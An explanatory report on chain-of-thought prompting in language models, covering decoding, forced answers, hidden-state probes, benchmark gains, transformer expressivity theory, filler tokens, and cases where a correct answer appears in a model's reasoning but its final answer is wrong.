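# Chain-of-thought prompting and the gap between finding an answer and recognising it

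## Finding an answer, recognising it and giving it

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get better answers from a language model, the kind of program behind systems such as ChatGPT, by having it write out some reasoning before it answers. The user either shows the model worked examples or adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" after the question. The reasoning text is called the chain of thought. Models often answer much more accurately this way on problems that take several steps, especially arithmetic. But sometimes the correct answer appears in the chain of thought and the model gives a different final answer.

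*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the appended phrase as a general method, includes a small example from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The question was: "Where is a well used toy car likely to be found?" The options were a child's room, a boy's bedroom, one's own home, a toy store and a house. Asked directly, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, chose the child's room, which is the correct answer according to the key. With the phrase added, it wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and a child's room is likely to be in a house, so a toy car is likely to be in a house. It then chose "house" instead.

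### How a model comes to write a chain of thought

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this step produces sentences and whole essays. Whatever the model has already written therefore becomes part of its input, just like the user's question.

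Decoding is the rule for picking the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.6 these become about 73%, 23% and 4%, so the most likely token gains at the expense of the others. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, sampled at 0.6 and also set "top-p" to 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach 95% of the total. In the example, that would remove the third token.

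How much we can infer from one lost answer depends on the decoding rule. Kojima and colleagues decoded greedily throughout, so the toy-car result was not due to random sampling. Under sampling, a model may drop a correct answer in one run and keep it in the next. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey with experiments of its own, reports that reversals from right to wrong are more common than random decoding alone would explain. However, we cannot tell from a single sampled chain whether its reversal was due to chance.

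Kojima and colleagues used a second prompt to extract the answer from a chain of thought. The first prompt contained the question and "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning. The second prompt repeated all of this text, including the reasoning, and added "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". They took the first capital letter in the model's output that named an option. For the direct answer, they skipped the reasoning and put "Among A through E, the answer is" straight after the question.

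Reasoning models do not need to be told to think step by step, because their developers have trained them to write a long chain of thought before every answer, usually between markers that separate it from the answer. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek also released the R1-Distill series, smaller models trained to imitate reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Researchers often use these smaller models because anyone can download them and examine their internal computations.

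The chains are far longer than the three sentences about the toy car. Zhou and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per problem in their main runs and 16,384 in another, where 11% of chains still hit the limit. A chain of that length commonly contains several attempts at the problem, and an attempt can end in a complete answer before the model writes "wait" or "alternatively" and starts over. A candidate answer is an answer to the whole question that appears before the final one. With more attempts, the model has more chances both to find the right candidate and to abandon it.

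### Four events in one short answer

In the toy-car case, the claim that the model "knew the answer and then talked itself out of it" combines four events that need separate evidence.

A candidate appears when the text contains an answer to the question, as "child's room" seems to do in the model's opening sentence. The model recognises a candidate if it treats it as correct, and endorses a candidate by giving it as the final answer. Here it endorsed "house". Someone may then use the chain to explain how the model reached its answer. In this case, the explanation would be that the model chose "house" because a child's room is in a house.

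Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, distinguish producing a candidate answer from endorsing it in much the same way. They gave Japanese children's riddles to 38 models and, where the reasoning was available, looked for cases in which a model wrote down the correct answer but then gave a wrong one. They call this "verification failure". The name suggests that the model's checking went wrong, but they observed only that the correct answer appeared in the reasoning and was not the one given.

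The toy-car case is a good test of these distinctions, partly because its answer key is debatable. Nearly every child's room is in somebody's home, so on a literal reading "house" can hardly be a less likely place for a toy car than a child's room. The key makes sense only if the correct answer is meant to be the most specific reasonable one. CommonsenseQA has a wider problem with its keyed answers. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) compared them with people's ratings of how plausible each option was, and in over 20% of the sampled questions the keyed answer was not the highest rated. This does not show that the toy-car key is wrong, but it does mean that a model said to have lost the correct answer may have moved from one defensible answer to another.

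In the main text of *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues say that the output's reasoning is correct. In the appendix, they classify the same output as a "CommonSense Mistake", a category that includes 62% of the 50 wrong CommonsenseQA answers they examined. The two labels are compatible, since they describe answers in that category as often logically sound but lacking common sense. Still, anyone who attributes the failure to faulty reasoning would have to identify the faulty step, and it is not obvious that there is one.

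There is also a doubt about the candidate. The words "child's room" occur in the chain, but they occur as a premise about where toy cars are. The model never wrote that option A was the answer. In a multiple-choice question the correct option is part of the prompt, so its wording can easily turn up in the reasoning for some other purpose. Two more outputs from the same appendix make the contrast plainer:

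- One question asks where you can use a piano in your neighbourhood if you don't have one. The model went through the options, wrote that going to a neighbour's house "seems like a lot to ask", and chose a music store. The key has the neighbour's house. Here the text takes up the correct option as a possible answer and turns it down.
- Another question says that Adam bought 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and had 4 left after riding the ferris wheel, and asks what the ride cost him. The model worked out that he had used 9 tickets and spent 81 dollars on the ride, which is correct and answers the whole question. It then subtracted 81 from the 117 dollars he had paid for all the tickets, and answered 36.

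The ticket problem is the clearest of the three cases because the answer key is beyond dispute and the model had stated 81 dollars as the cost of the ride. Searching the text for the correct answer would group all three cases together. Mizumoto and colleagues use roughly this method, counting a wrong final answer as a verification failure if an accepted form of the right answer appears verbatim anywhere earlier in the reasoning. This method can include phrases that were never candidate answers and miss candidate answers in unexpected wording.

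Endorsement also depends on a scoring rule, even though it looks easy to observe. Asked what would be necessary for getting in shape, text-davinci-002 answered "B, C, and D". The rule took only the first letter, and B ("exercise") was the correct option, so the answer was scored as correct. When Kojima and colleagues examined 50 CommonsenseQA answers scored as correct, they judged the chain of thought incorrect in 22%, mainly because the model had not narrowed its choice to one option.

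The toy-car case gives only limited support for treating the chain as an account of the answer. The model chose the child's room without the reasoning and "house" with it. Decoding was greedy both times, so the added text very probably changed the answer, but it is unclear how. The model may have followed the argument from room to house, or it may simply have repeated the last place named before the request for an answer, which was also "house".

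### What "recognise" means here

We can't tell from the toy-car output whether the model recognised the child's room as correct when it came up halfway through the chain of thought. The direct answer shows only what the model chooses when given the question alone.

This report uses "recognise" in a functional sense, with no claim about awareness. A model recognises a correct candidate to the extent that its internal states, its judgements when asked, or its behaviour differ measurably, and in the right direction, between correct and incorrect candidates. Stopping soon after a correct candidate is one such behaviour. Mizumoto and colleagues make the same reservation about "metacognitive", by which they mean monitoring, evaluation and stopping.

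The three kinds of evidence can conflict. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is true, but that models asked for a confidence score often give high scores to wrong answers. A model could therefore pass one test of recognition and fail another on the same answer.

Researchers check a chain against an answer key that the model doesn't have. When they write that a chain "held the correct answer" at some point, they mean that the text at that point matched the key. To the model, 81 dollars and 36 dollars are both results of subtracting and multiplying numbers in the problem. Any signal that favours 81 has to come from what the model learned in training, applied to the text it is processing. Some correct candidates may be lucky guesses that the model had no good grounds to keep, so a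 lost answer is not necessarily one the model had identified as correct.

### Forced answers and probes

Two instruments let researchers look inside a chain without relying on the words that happen to appear there.

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when someone cuts off its reasoning at a chosen point and asks for an answer at once. For the toy car, one would keep only the first sentence of the chain and add "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". If the model then chose the child's room, it would already have had the keyed answer, and the later sentences would have changed it. If it chose "house", the words "child's room" had never been its answer.

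With long chains, Zhou and colleagues force an answer every 512 tokens. They copy the text so far, close the reasoning in the copy and prompt for an answer of at most 48 tokens, decoded greedily. The original chain continues unaffected, so each chain yields a series of forced answers and a final answer to compare them with. *Settle* (2026) reads out answers repeatedly in a similar way. Of 500 chains that the model Qwen3-4B produced on a set of mathematics problems, 87.8% reached an early point after which every readout was correct. Among those chains, the median point was about a fifth of the way through.

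Forcing shows what the model would answer if stopped, which may not be an answer it was about to give. Zhou and colleagues checked how much the wording of their forcing text mattered. Where a cut-off chain also produced an answer without that text, the two answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. That is good enough for comparing averages across groups of chains, but a single forced answer deserves some caution. Checks at intervals also miss anything that appears and disappears between them.

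A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's hidden states instead of from the answer itself. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one of the model's layers uses to represent the text up to a given token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, *a* and *b*, and a probe computed the score 2*a* − *b* and converted it into a probability that the answer is correct with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A state of (1.2, 0.4) would give a score of 2.0 and a probability of about 0.88. A state of (−0.3, 0.9) would give a score of −1.5 and a probability of about 0.18. Training adjusts the weights, here 2 and −1, until the probabilities fit a large number of labelled examples.

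Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built their probes this way. They divided each chain into chunks, starting a new one where words such as "wait" or "double-check" signalled a new attempt. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk and marked it right or wrong against the answer key. They merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one. They then trained the probes to predict the mark from the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token. Using a model to extract answers is a stricter way to identify candidates than searching for a string, because it should exclude phrases that merely occur in a premise, but it depends on Gemini's accuracy.

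The labels again come from the answer key. A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can predict from the hidden states whether an answer is correct. It does not show whether the model uses that information when it picks the next token.

### The tests

Five sets of questions recur in this research:

- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic word problems with a number as the answer, 1,319 of them in the usual test set.
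- MATH-500: 500 problems in the style of school mathematics competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5 in difficulty.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options.
- MMLU-Pro: about 12,000 questions across academic and professional subjects, mostly with ten options.

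Whether a correct candidate counts as a lost answer depends partly on the answer format. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on GPQA Diamond and about a tenth of the time on MMLU-Pro, so some correct candidates on those benchmarks will be accidents. A guess almost never succeeds on AIME, so a correct number that a model gives as its result is much better evidence that the model had solved the problem.

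## What adding "Let's think step by step" does to a model's output

"Let's think step by step" is a short version of a technique that users of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in 2020, discovered by trial and error. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, dates the discovery to July 2020. Early OpenAI customers and players of AI Dungeon 2, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model got most simple arithmetic wrong, including multiplication. They could get the right answer by setting up a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem one step at a time.

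An early blog post, *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, gives the probabilities behind one such change. The prompt listed four products, each with a verdict on whether it was a good product to sell to a startup, and left the verdict on a fifth, a "legal compliance tool suite", for GPT-3 to fill in. The model gave "Yes" a probability of 53% and "No" 42%. The author then added a line of reasoning to each example and had the model write its own line before the fifth verdict. The model wrote that startups are small and don't have a legal department, and the probability of "No" rose to 88%. The author considered "No" correct, which is debatable. The model's line also closely resembles one of the examples, which said that startups are usually too small to have an in-house legal team. The extra text clearly changed the answer, but some of the effect may have come from the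 examples rather than the model's own line.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited these users and looked for prompts that would work without a person guiding the model through each problem. One was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They illustrated it by asking for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x·x. GPT-3 first answered 27 (the right answer is 81), then correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, and then gave 27 again. They also warn that reasoning after a premature verdict only rationalises it, and this example looks like a case of that.

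### Worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the method its usual name and measured it on standard tests. Their arithmetic prompt gave eight problems with written-out solutions before the new question. They illustrate the method with a shorter prompt that has one solved problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution adds 6 to 5 before it gives the answer. The new question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the example contained only the answer, but when the example included the solution, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Researchers call a prompt with solved examples "few-shot" and a prompt without any "zero-shot".

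Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). But only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Even the largest models improved little or not at all on problems that took a single operation.

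Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led LaMDA, another large Google model, to a correct answer on GSM8K, and found that all but two were sound. Of 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with a minor mistake such as a miscalculation or one missing step, and 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. In this sample, a correct answer was therefore a good sign that the written reasoning was correct, but a wrong answer gave little indication of how much of the reasoning was wrong.

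### From the phrase to a score

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* replaced the solved examples with the same phrase for every kind of question. As with the toy car, the first prompt gets the model to reason, and the second gets it to give the answer in the required format. For arithmetic problems, the second prompt ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A parser, a simple program that searches text for a pattern, then takes the first item of the right kind from the model's reply. If the reply is "probably 375 and 376", the parser records 375.

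A wrong score can therefore come from the reasoning, from the reply to the second prompt, or from the parser. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests with two versions of the answer phrase, one tailored to the format of the answer and one that was simply "The answer is". Some of the results for text-davinci-002, in percent correct, were as follows:

| Test | Direct, tailored phrase | Step by step, tailored phrase | Direct, "The answer is" | Step by step, "The answer is" |
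|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Date Understanding (working out a date) | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |

The StrategyQA row calls for caution because the gain depends on the phrase used to ask for the answer. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score roughly 50%, so ignorance can't explain the direct-answer score of 12.7%. Changing only that phrase raised the score to 54.3%, so most of the direct answers had probably failed on format. Step-by-step reasoning appears to add 42 points with the tailored phrase but subtracts 2 with the plain one. The Coin Flip gain also shrinks, from 79 points to a still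 large 34. The arithmetic gains hardly depend on the phrase, at 61 and 57 points on MultiArith and 30 and 28 on GSM8K.

Few-shot prompts mostly avoid this problem because every solved example ends with "The answer is" and the model copies the pattern. Forced answers still have the problem because they also depend on an inserted phrase. A model can fail to give a usable answer at a point where it would otherwise have given the right one.

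Reynolds and McDonell had also made an early attempt to use a model's own predictions to decide when to ask for the answer. They wanted to insert "Thus, the correct answer is" once the reasoning was complete, but a program can't easily tell when that is. So after each token they computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to that fragment as the next piece of text, and they inserted it where the probability peaked.

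### How far the 2022 gains extended

These figures come from a model that is now several generations old, and they are mainly of historical interest. Even for that model, the results varied widely between tests. The phrase made little difference on two sets of arithmetic problems that do not need several steps. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on SingleEq and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub. On CommonsenseQA, adding the phrase lowered accuracy with either answer phrase.

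Eight worked examples gave higher accuracy than the phrase, 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, but they had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put examples from CommonsenseQA in front of MultiArith problems, accuracy was 27.0%. The phrase's main practical advantage was that it didn't need examples matched to the task.

The phrase's effect depended on model size, much as the effect of worked examples had. As models grew, accuracy on MultiArith and GSM8K rose steeply with a chain of thought, but slowly or hardly at all without one. Small models got no benefit. Adding the phrase raised the largest PaLM's accuracy from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

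Kojima and colleagues also tried PaLM with self-consistency, which samples many chains for each question and takes the most common final answer. This raised its GSM8K score from 43.0% to 70.1%. On many of the problems that PaLM got wrong with a single greedy chain, the right answer was the most common one across repeated attempts, so those failures were not due to a plain inability to solve the problem.

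The exact wording of the phrase also had a large effect. On MultiArith, "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as the full phrase, and Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about splitting the problem into steps scored 72.2%. "Let's think" scored only 57.5%. "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby" scored 17.5%, about the same as no phrase at all. With the restaurant sentence, the model still had room to write before the second prompt asked for an answer, so having that room was evidently not enough to improve the score. "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" scored 18.7%, which is harder to interpret because the model may have followed the instruction, or it may not have worked through the problems at all.

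Each change in score is a net figure: the share of questions the phrase corrected minus the share it turned from right to wrong. On CommonsenseQA, a fall of 4.2 points means the phrase turned at least 4.2% of the questions from right to wrong, and more if it also corrected some. On MultiArith, the model got 17.7% of the problems right without the phrase, and it could have got some of these wrong with the phrase and still gained 61 points overall. Kojima and colleagues noticed that on MultiArith the model tended to continue with unnecessary steps after reaching a correct answer, and to change the answer as a result.

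### Why written steps can help

All the models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A model that answers immediately must solve the problem before it produces the first token of the answer, and the number of layers limits how many operations it can perform one after another. A chain of thought removes this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, where the first layer can build on a result from the last layer of the previous pass.

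Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups 200 times. To find the ball without writing anything down, a model would have to combine 200 swaps, whose order matters, in a fixed number of layers. If it writes the ball's position after every swap, each step requires only the last position and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add in principle. They asked which problems some transformer could solve as the length of the input, n, grows without limit, and found that the answer depends on how many tokens it may write first:

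- With no written steps, earlier work had shown that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Under standard conjectures, they do not include the cups, or the question of whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
- With a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n (about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens), transformers may gain slightly, but Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where this helps.
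- With a number of steps proportional to n, they can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are a problem of this kind, with one state for each position of the ball.
- With a number of steps that may grow as any fixed power of n, they can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The network problem is among them and needs about n² steps.

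The central result behind this list is a pair of bounds:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within the given amount of time or memory. In the proof of the left-hand side, the transformer imitates a Turing machine and writes one token for each step, and these tokens serve as its memory. To read the machine's tape, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the current position, then looks back for what the machine last wrote there.

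Merrill and Sabharwal cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports Li and colleagues' finding that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use a chain to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise take proportionally more layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain's length is unlimited.

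These theorems show what transformers could do with suitable parameters, which training may not find. The constructions also assume slightly modified transformers. The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they can't explain why text-davinci-002 needed a chain for a word problem with three operations. *NN Inner Monologue* gives a simpler explanation that fits such cases better. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole problem right with probability pⁿ. With five steps, 90% accuracy per step gives 59% overall, and 99% gives 95%. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, so p goes up. Unnecessary steps, however, add more chances of error.

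### Dots instead of words

Wei and colleagues tested whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, whatever the words are. They had their models write a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the equation that would solve the problem. The models did about as well as when they answered directly. In another test, the models wrote the reasoning after the answer. This didn't help either, so the worked examples were not just helping the models recall relevant knowledge.

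In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that dots can nevertheless help a transformer trained to use them. Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of items, each a few digits long, and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1) and so do their second digits (5 + 2 + 3). Pfau and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch. With 12 items of three digits each, it got 66% right, which they describe as near random, when it had to answer at once, and 100% when it could first output a row of dots. With six items, it could learn the task either way.

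The dots contain no information, but the model computes a hidden state at each one. Pfau and colleagues describe how the model could use these states to solve 3SUM. At each dot it would add a different pair of items, and at the next layer it would check whether a third item brings the sum to zero. At the answer, it would check whether any of the dots had found such a triple. In support of this, they froze the trained model except for its last attention layer (the part that gathers information from other positions) and retrained that layer. Accuracy rose as they let it use more of the dots.

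This method works because the pairs are independent, so the model can handle them all in parallel. The cups are different because the position after the fiftieth swap depends on the position after the forty-ninth. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer using dots stays within TC⁰ even if the number of dots grows as a power of the input length. Dots let a model do more computation in parallel, and written results also let it do more in sequence.

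The small model did not easily learn to use the dots. Training on dots alone left it at about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than without them. It succeeded when half of the training examples spelled out the pairwise sums, but almost never when those written examples instead followed a more natural order, in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler tokens on common tests, and Pfau and colleagues thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit.

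That prediction no longer holds for some larger models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more whose developers had not trained them to use filler. In one task, the models had to use a chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, to find 3da − 79. With filler between the question and the answer, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Dots, numbers in order and letters of the alphabet helped about equally. On a simpler task, letters or numbers in scrambled order helped less, and filler before the question did not help at all.

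Although the equations have to be solved in order, the filler seems to give the model more positions in which to do its ordinary single-pass computation, rather than replace written steps. Brauer and colleagues used a logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the tokens the model would favour if that state were the final one. With filler, the intermediate results appeared in the same order from layer to layer as when the model answered at once, but spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. A problem that needs enough steps in sequence should still be too much for a single pass, even with filler.

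Extra computation therefore explains part of the improvement for some models and tasks. It doesn't explain the 2022 gains well, because neither the dots nor the restaurant sentence helped, and the models improved only when they wrote relevant steps before the answer.

### Where the gains are

If written steps mainly help a model carry out operations in sequence, they should help most with calculation and formal logic. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) report this pattern. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct one, giving 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. For all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

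Published comparisons could be a biased sample, since authors may be more likely to report a method where it works. Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets, with greedy decoding, and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. On commonsense questions, reading comprehension and similar tasks, there was little or no difference. They tested each model's results on 13 of the non-mathematical datasets for statistical significance and found a significant benefit in 59 of the 182 comparisons. Of these 59, 26 came from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which both include mathematics.

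On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. A question with no equation in it counts as mathematical if the model writes one while answering, so the split depends partly on how the model answered and not just on the subject. The result is good evidence that the chain helps when the model calculates, but weaker evidence about which questions a user should expect it to help with.

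Another experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For GSM8K, the models first wrote a plan in the form of a short computer program. They then either gave the answer straight from the plan, worked through the plan step by step, or had a Python interpreter run it. On many datasets, having the plan accounted for only part of the improvement over direct answers. Working through it step by step added more, and using the interpreter usually worked best. The main difficulty for these models was carrying out the steps and keeping track of the results, which is where the theory predicts a chain of thought would help.

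Chain of thought has an advantage in this comparison because it uses more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues say that a fair test would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts. They therefore do not count the 0.7-point gain on other tasks as a success for the method.

These results also put the toy-car question from CommonsenseQA in context. The question requires no calculation, so a chain of thought adds little, but each extra sentence can still lead the model away from the answer it would have given directly. The same risk exists in arithmetic, but the average gain is so large that the risk is easy to overlook.

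### Models that reason without the phrase

By 2024 the phrase was already becoming unnecessary. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning by default when given a reasoning problem. To get direct answers for comparison, the researchers told the models to answer immediately. Reasoning models took this further. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, models at the beginning of 2025 used strategies such as step-by-step thinking only when prompted, but most new models came to use them by default.

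In 2022, Kojima and colleagues compared a chain of thought with an immediate answer. But a reasoning model writes a chain of thought anyway, so adding "Let's think step by step" to a question compares one chain of thought with another. The 61-point gain on MultiArith and the averages from Sprague and colleagues therefore don't show how much the phrase helps a reasoning model. The phrase might still make the reasoning longer, or lead the model to explain itself again after its reasoning has ended, but only testing the same reasoning model with and without the phrase could show whether either of these improves accuracy.

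To find out what a chain of thought contributes to a reasoning model, researchers have to suppress it. Brauer and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.5 by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. The model then solved 31% of the equation problems, or 46% with filler. Woodruff and colleagues estimated in 2026 that leading models have about an even chance of solving a three-minute problem without a chain of thought (listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on Branwen's website).

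## How often a model passes through the right answer and ends wrong

Kojima and colleagues sorted 50 of the wrong answers that text-davinci-002 gave on MultiArith with "Let's think step by step" by type of mistake. In five of them (10%), the model had taken one unnecessary step. In one of these problems, the model had to work out the bill for a group of 15 people, 8 of them children, at a restaurant where adult meals cost 5 dollars and children eat free. It worked out that there were 7 adults and that their meals would cost 35 dollars, which is the right answer. It then wrote that "we just need to add the two numbers together", added the 8 children to the 35 dollars, and answered 43. This is called answer loss, where a model reaches the correct answer during its reasoning but finishes with a wrong one.

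Nothing in the chain suggests that 35 was wrong. The model went on calculating without checking it or comparing it with another candidate. It made a similar mistake on a problem from AddSub, an easier test. Melanie buys three video games and already owns four, and the question is how much she spent. The model added up the prices, wrote that she had spent $22.58 on video games, and then subtracted 4 for the games she already owned to get $18.58. In both cases the extra step mixes dollars with a number of people or games, so checking the units would have caught the mistake.

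The model got 21.3% of the MultiArith problems wrong, and about 10% of those errors came from an unnecessary step, so it lost about 2% of all problems this way. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22% of wrong answers. With eight worked examples in the prompt, only one of the model's 42 mistakes on the whole test was an unnecessary step. The solutions in those examples end as soon as they reach the answer, which may have helped the model stop in the right place.

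A model can also lose an answer after finishing the relevant reasoning. One GSM8K problem is to find how many cups of feed Wendi needs for her chickens' last meal of the day. PaLM correctly worked out that she needs 20 more cups, then began an irrelevant sentence about the distributive property. When given the second prompt, to state the answer, it wrote 12, although no step in the chain had replaced 20 with 12.

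Kojima and colleagues also compared PaLM's answers to GSM8K problems with and without the phrase. PaLM was right both ways on 7.7% of the problems, right only with the phrase on 35.3%, right only without it on 4.8%, and wrong both ways on the rest. With the phrase, it therefore missed more than a third of the problems it answered correctly without it. In some of these cases, the phrase made PaLM produce nothing but line breaks.

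Even when a model answers a problem correctly without a chain of thought and wrongly with one, the right answer may never have appeared in the chain. In one of these problems, a hiker has taken two hours to walk the first 6 miles of a 12-mile trail and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. She has to walk the rest at 6 miles per hour, which is the answer PaLM gave when it answered directly. With the phrase, it divided the remaining 6 miles by 4 to get 1.5 hours, then divided 6 by 1.5 and got 4. The number 6 appears several times in this chain, but only as a distance.

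### Searching the reasoning for the right answer

The hiker problem illustrates the main risk of searching a chain automatically for the correct answer, which is how Mizumoto and colleagues counted losses in their riddle study. Their 201 riddles depend on puns, ways of reading numbers, taking Chinese characters apart, or instructions hidden in the wording. They are hard for people as well as models. On a subset of 120, 126 people averaged 52.9%, while reasoning models averaged 17.6%. Each model had one attempt at each riddle, and four models produced reasoning logs that the researchers could use for the count:

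| Model | Riddles answered | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with the right one in the log | Share of wrong answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 194 | 122 | 48 | 39% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 199 | 157 | 48 | 31% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 201 | 140 | 35 | 25% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview (Google) | 201 | 172 | 9 | 5% | 4% |

Mizumoto and colleagues report losses as a share of wrong answers. This helps explain a model's mistakes but makes models hard to compare. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each lost 48 answers, and Grok's rate is higher mainly because it got fewer of the other riddles wrong. Their losses are almost equal as a share of all the riddles they answered.

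A third base, the riddles for which the model wrote the right answer either in the log or as its final answer, is more informative about recognition. Grok wrote the right answer for 120 riddles but ended with a wrong one in 40% of them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote it for only 90 and ended wrong in 53%, the highest rate of the four models. The rates for Claude and Gemini are 36% and 24%.

Gemini's low rate may have more to do with its logs than with better recognition. It reasoned in English on 94% of the riddles, and those logs averaged about 15 lines. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in Japanese and averaged 52 lines. A longer log gives the right word more chances to appear. The riddles are in Japanese, so the search would probably also miss a right answer written only in English.

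The rates Mizumoto and colleagues report could be too high or too low. They consider the rates a lower bound because the search misses right answers in unexpected wording, but it can also match words that were never candidate answers, like the 6 in the hiker problem. Scoring can also introduce errors. If a model's final answer was right but unusually worded, and the usual wording appeared in the log, the riddle would count as a loss. The study's main scoring, which also took the content of each response into account, gave DeepSeek-R1 46 correct answers and Gemini 22, while the automatic matching used for this count gave them 42 and 29.

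### Asking another model to judge each line of thought

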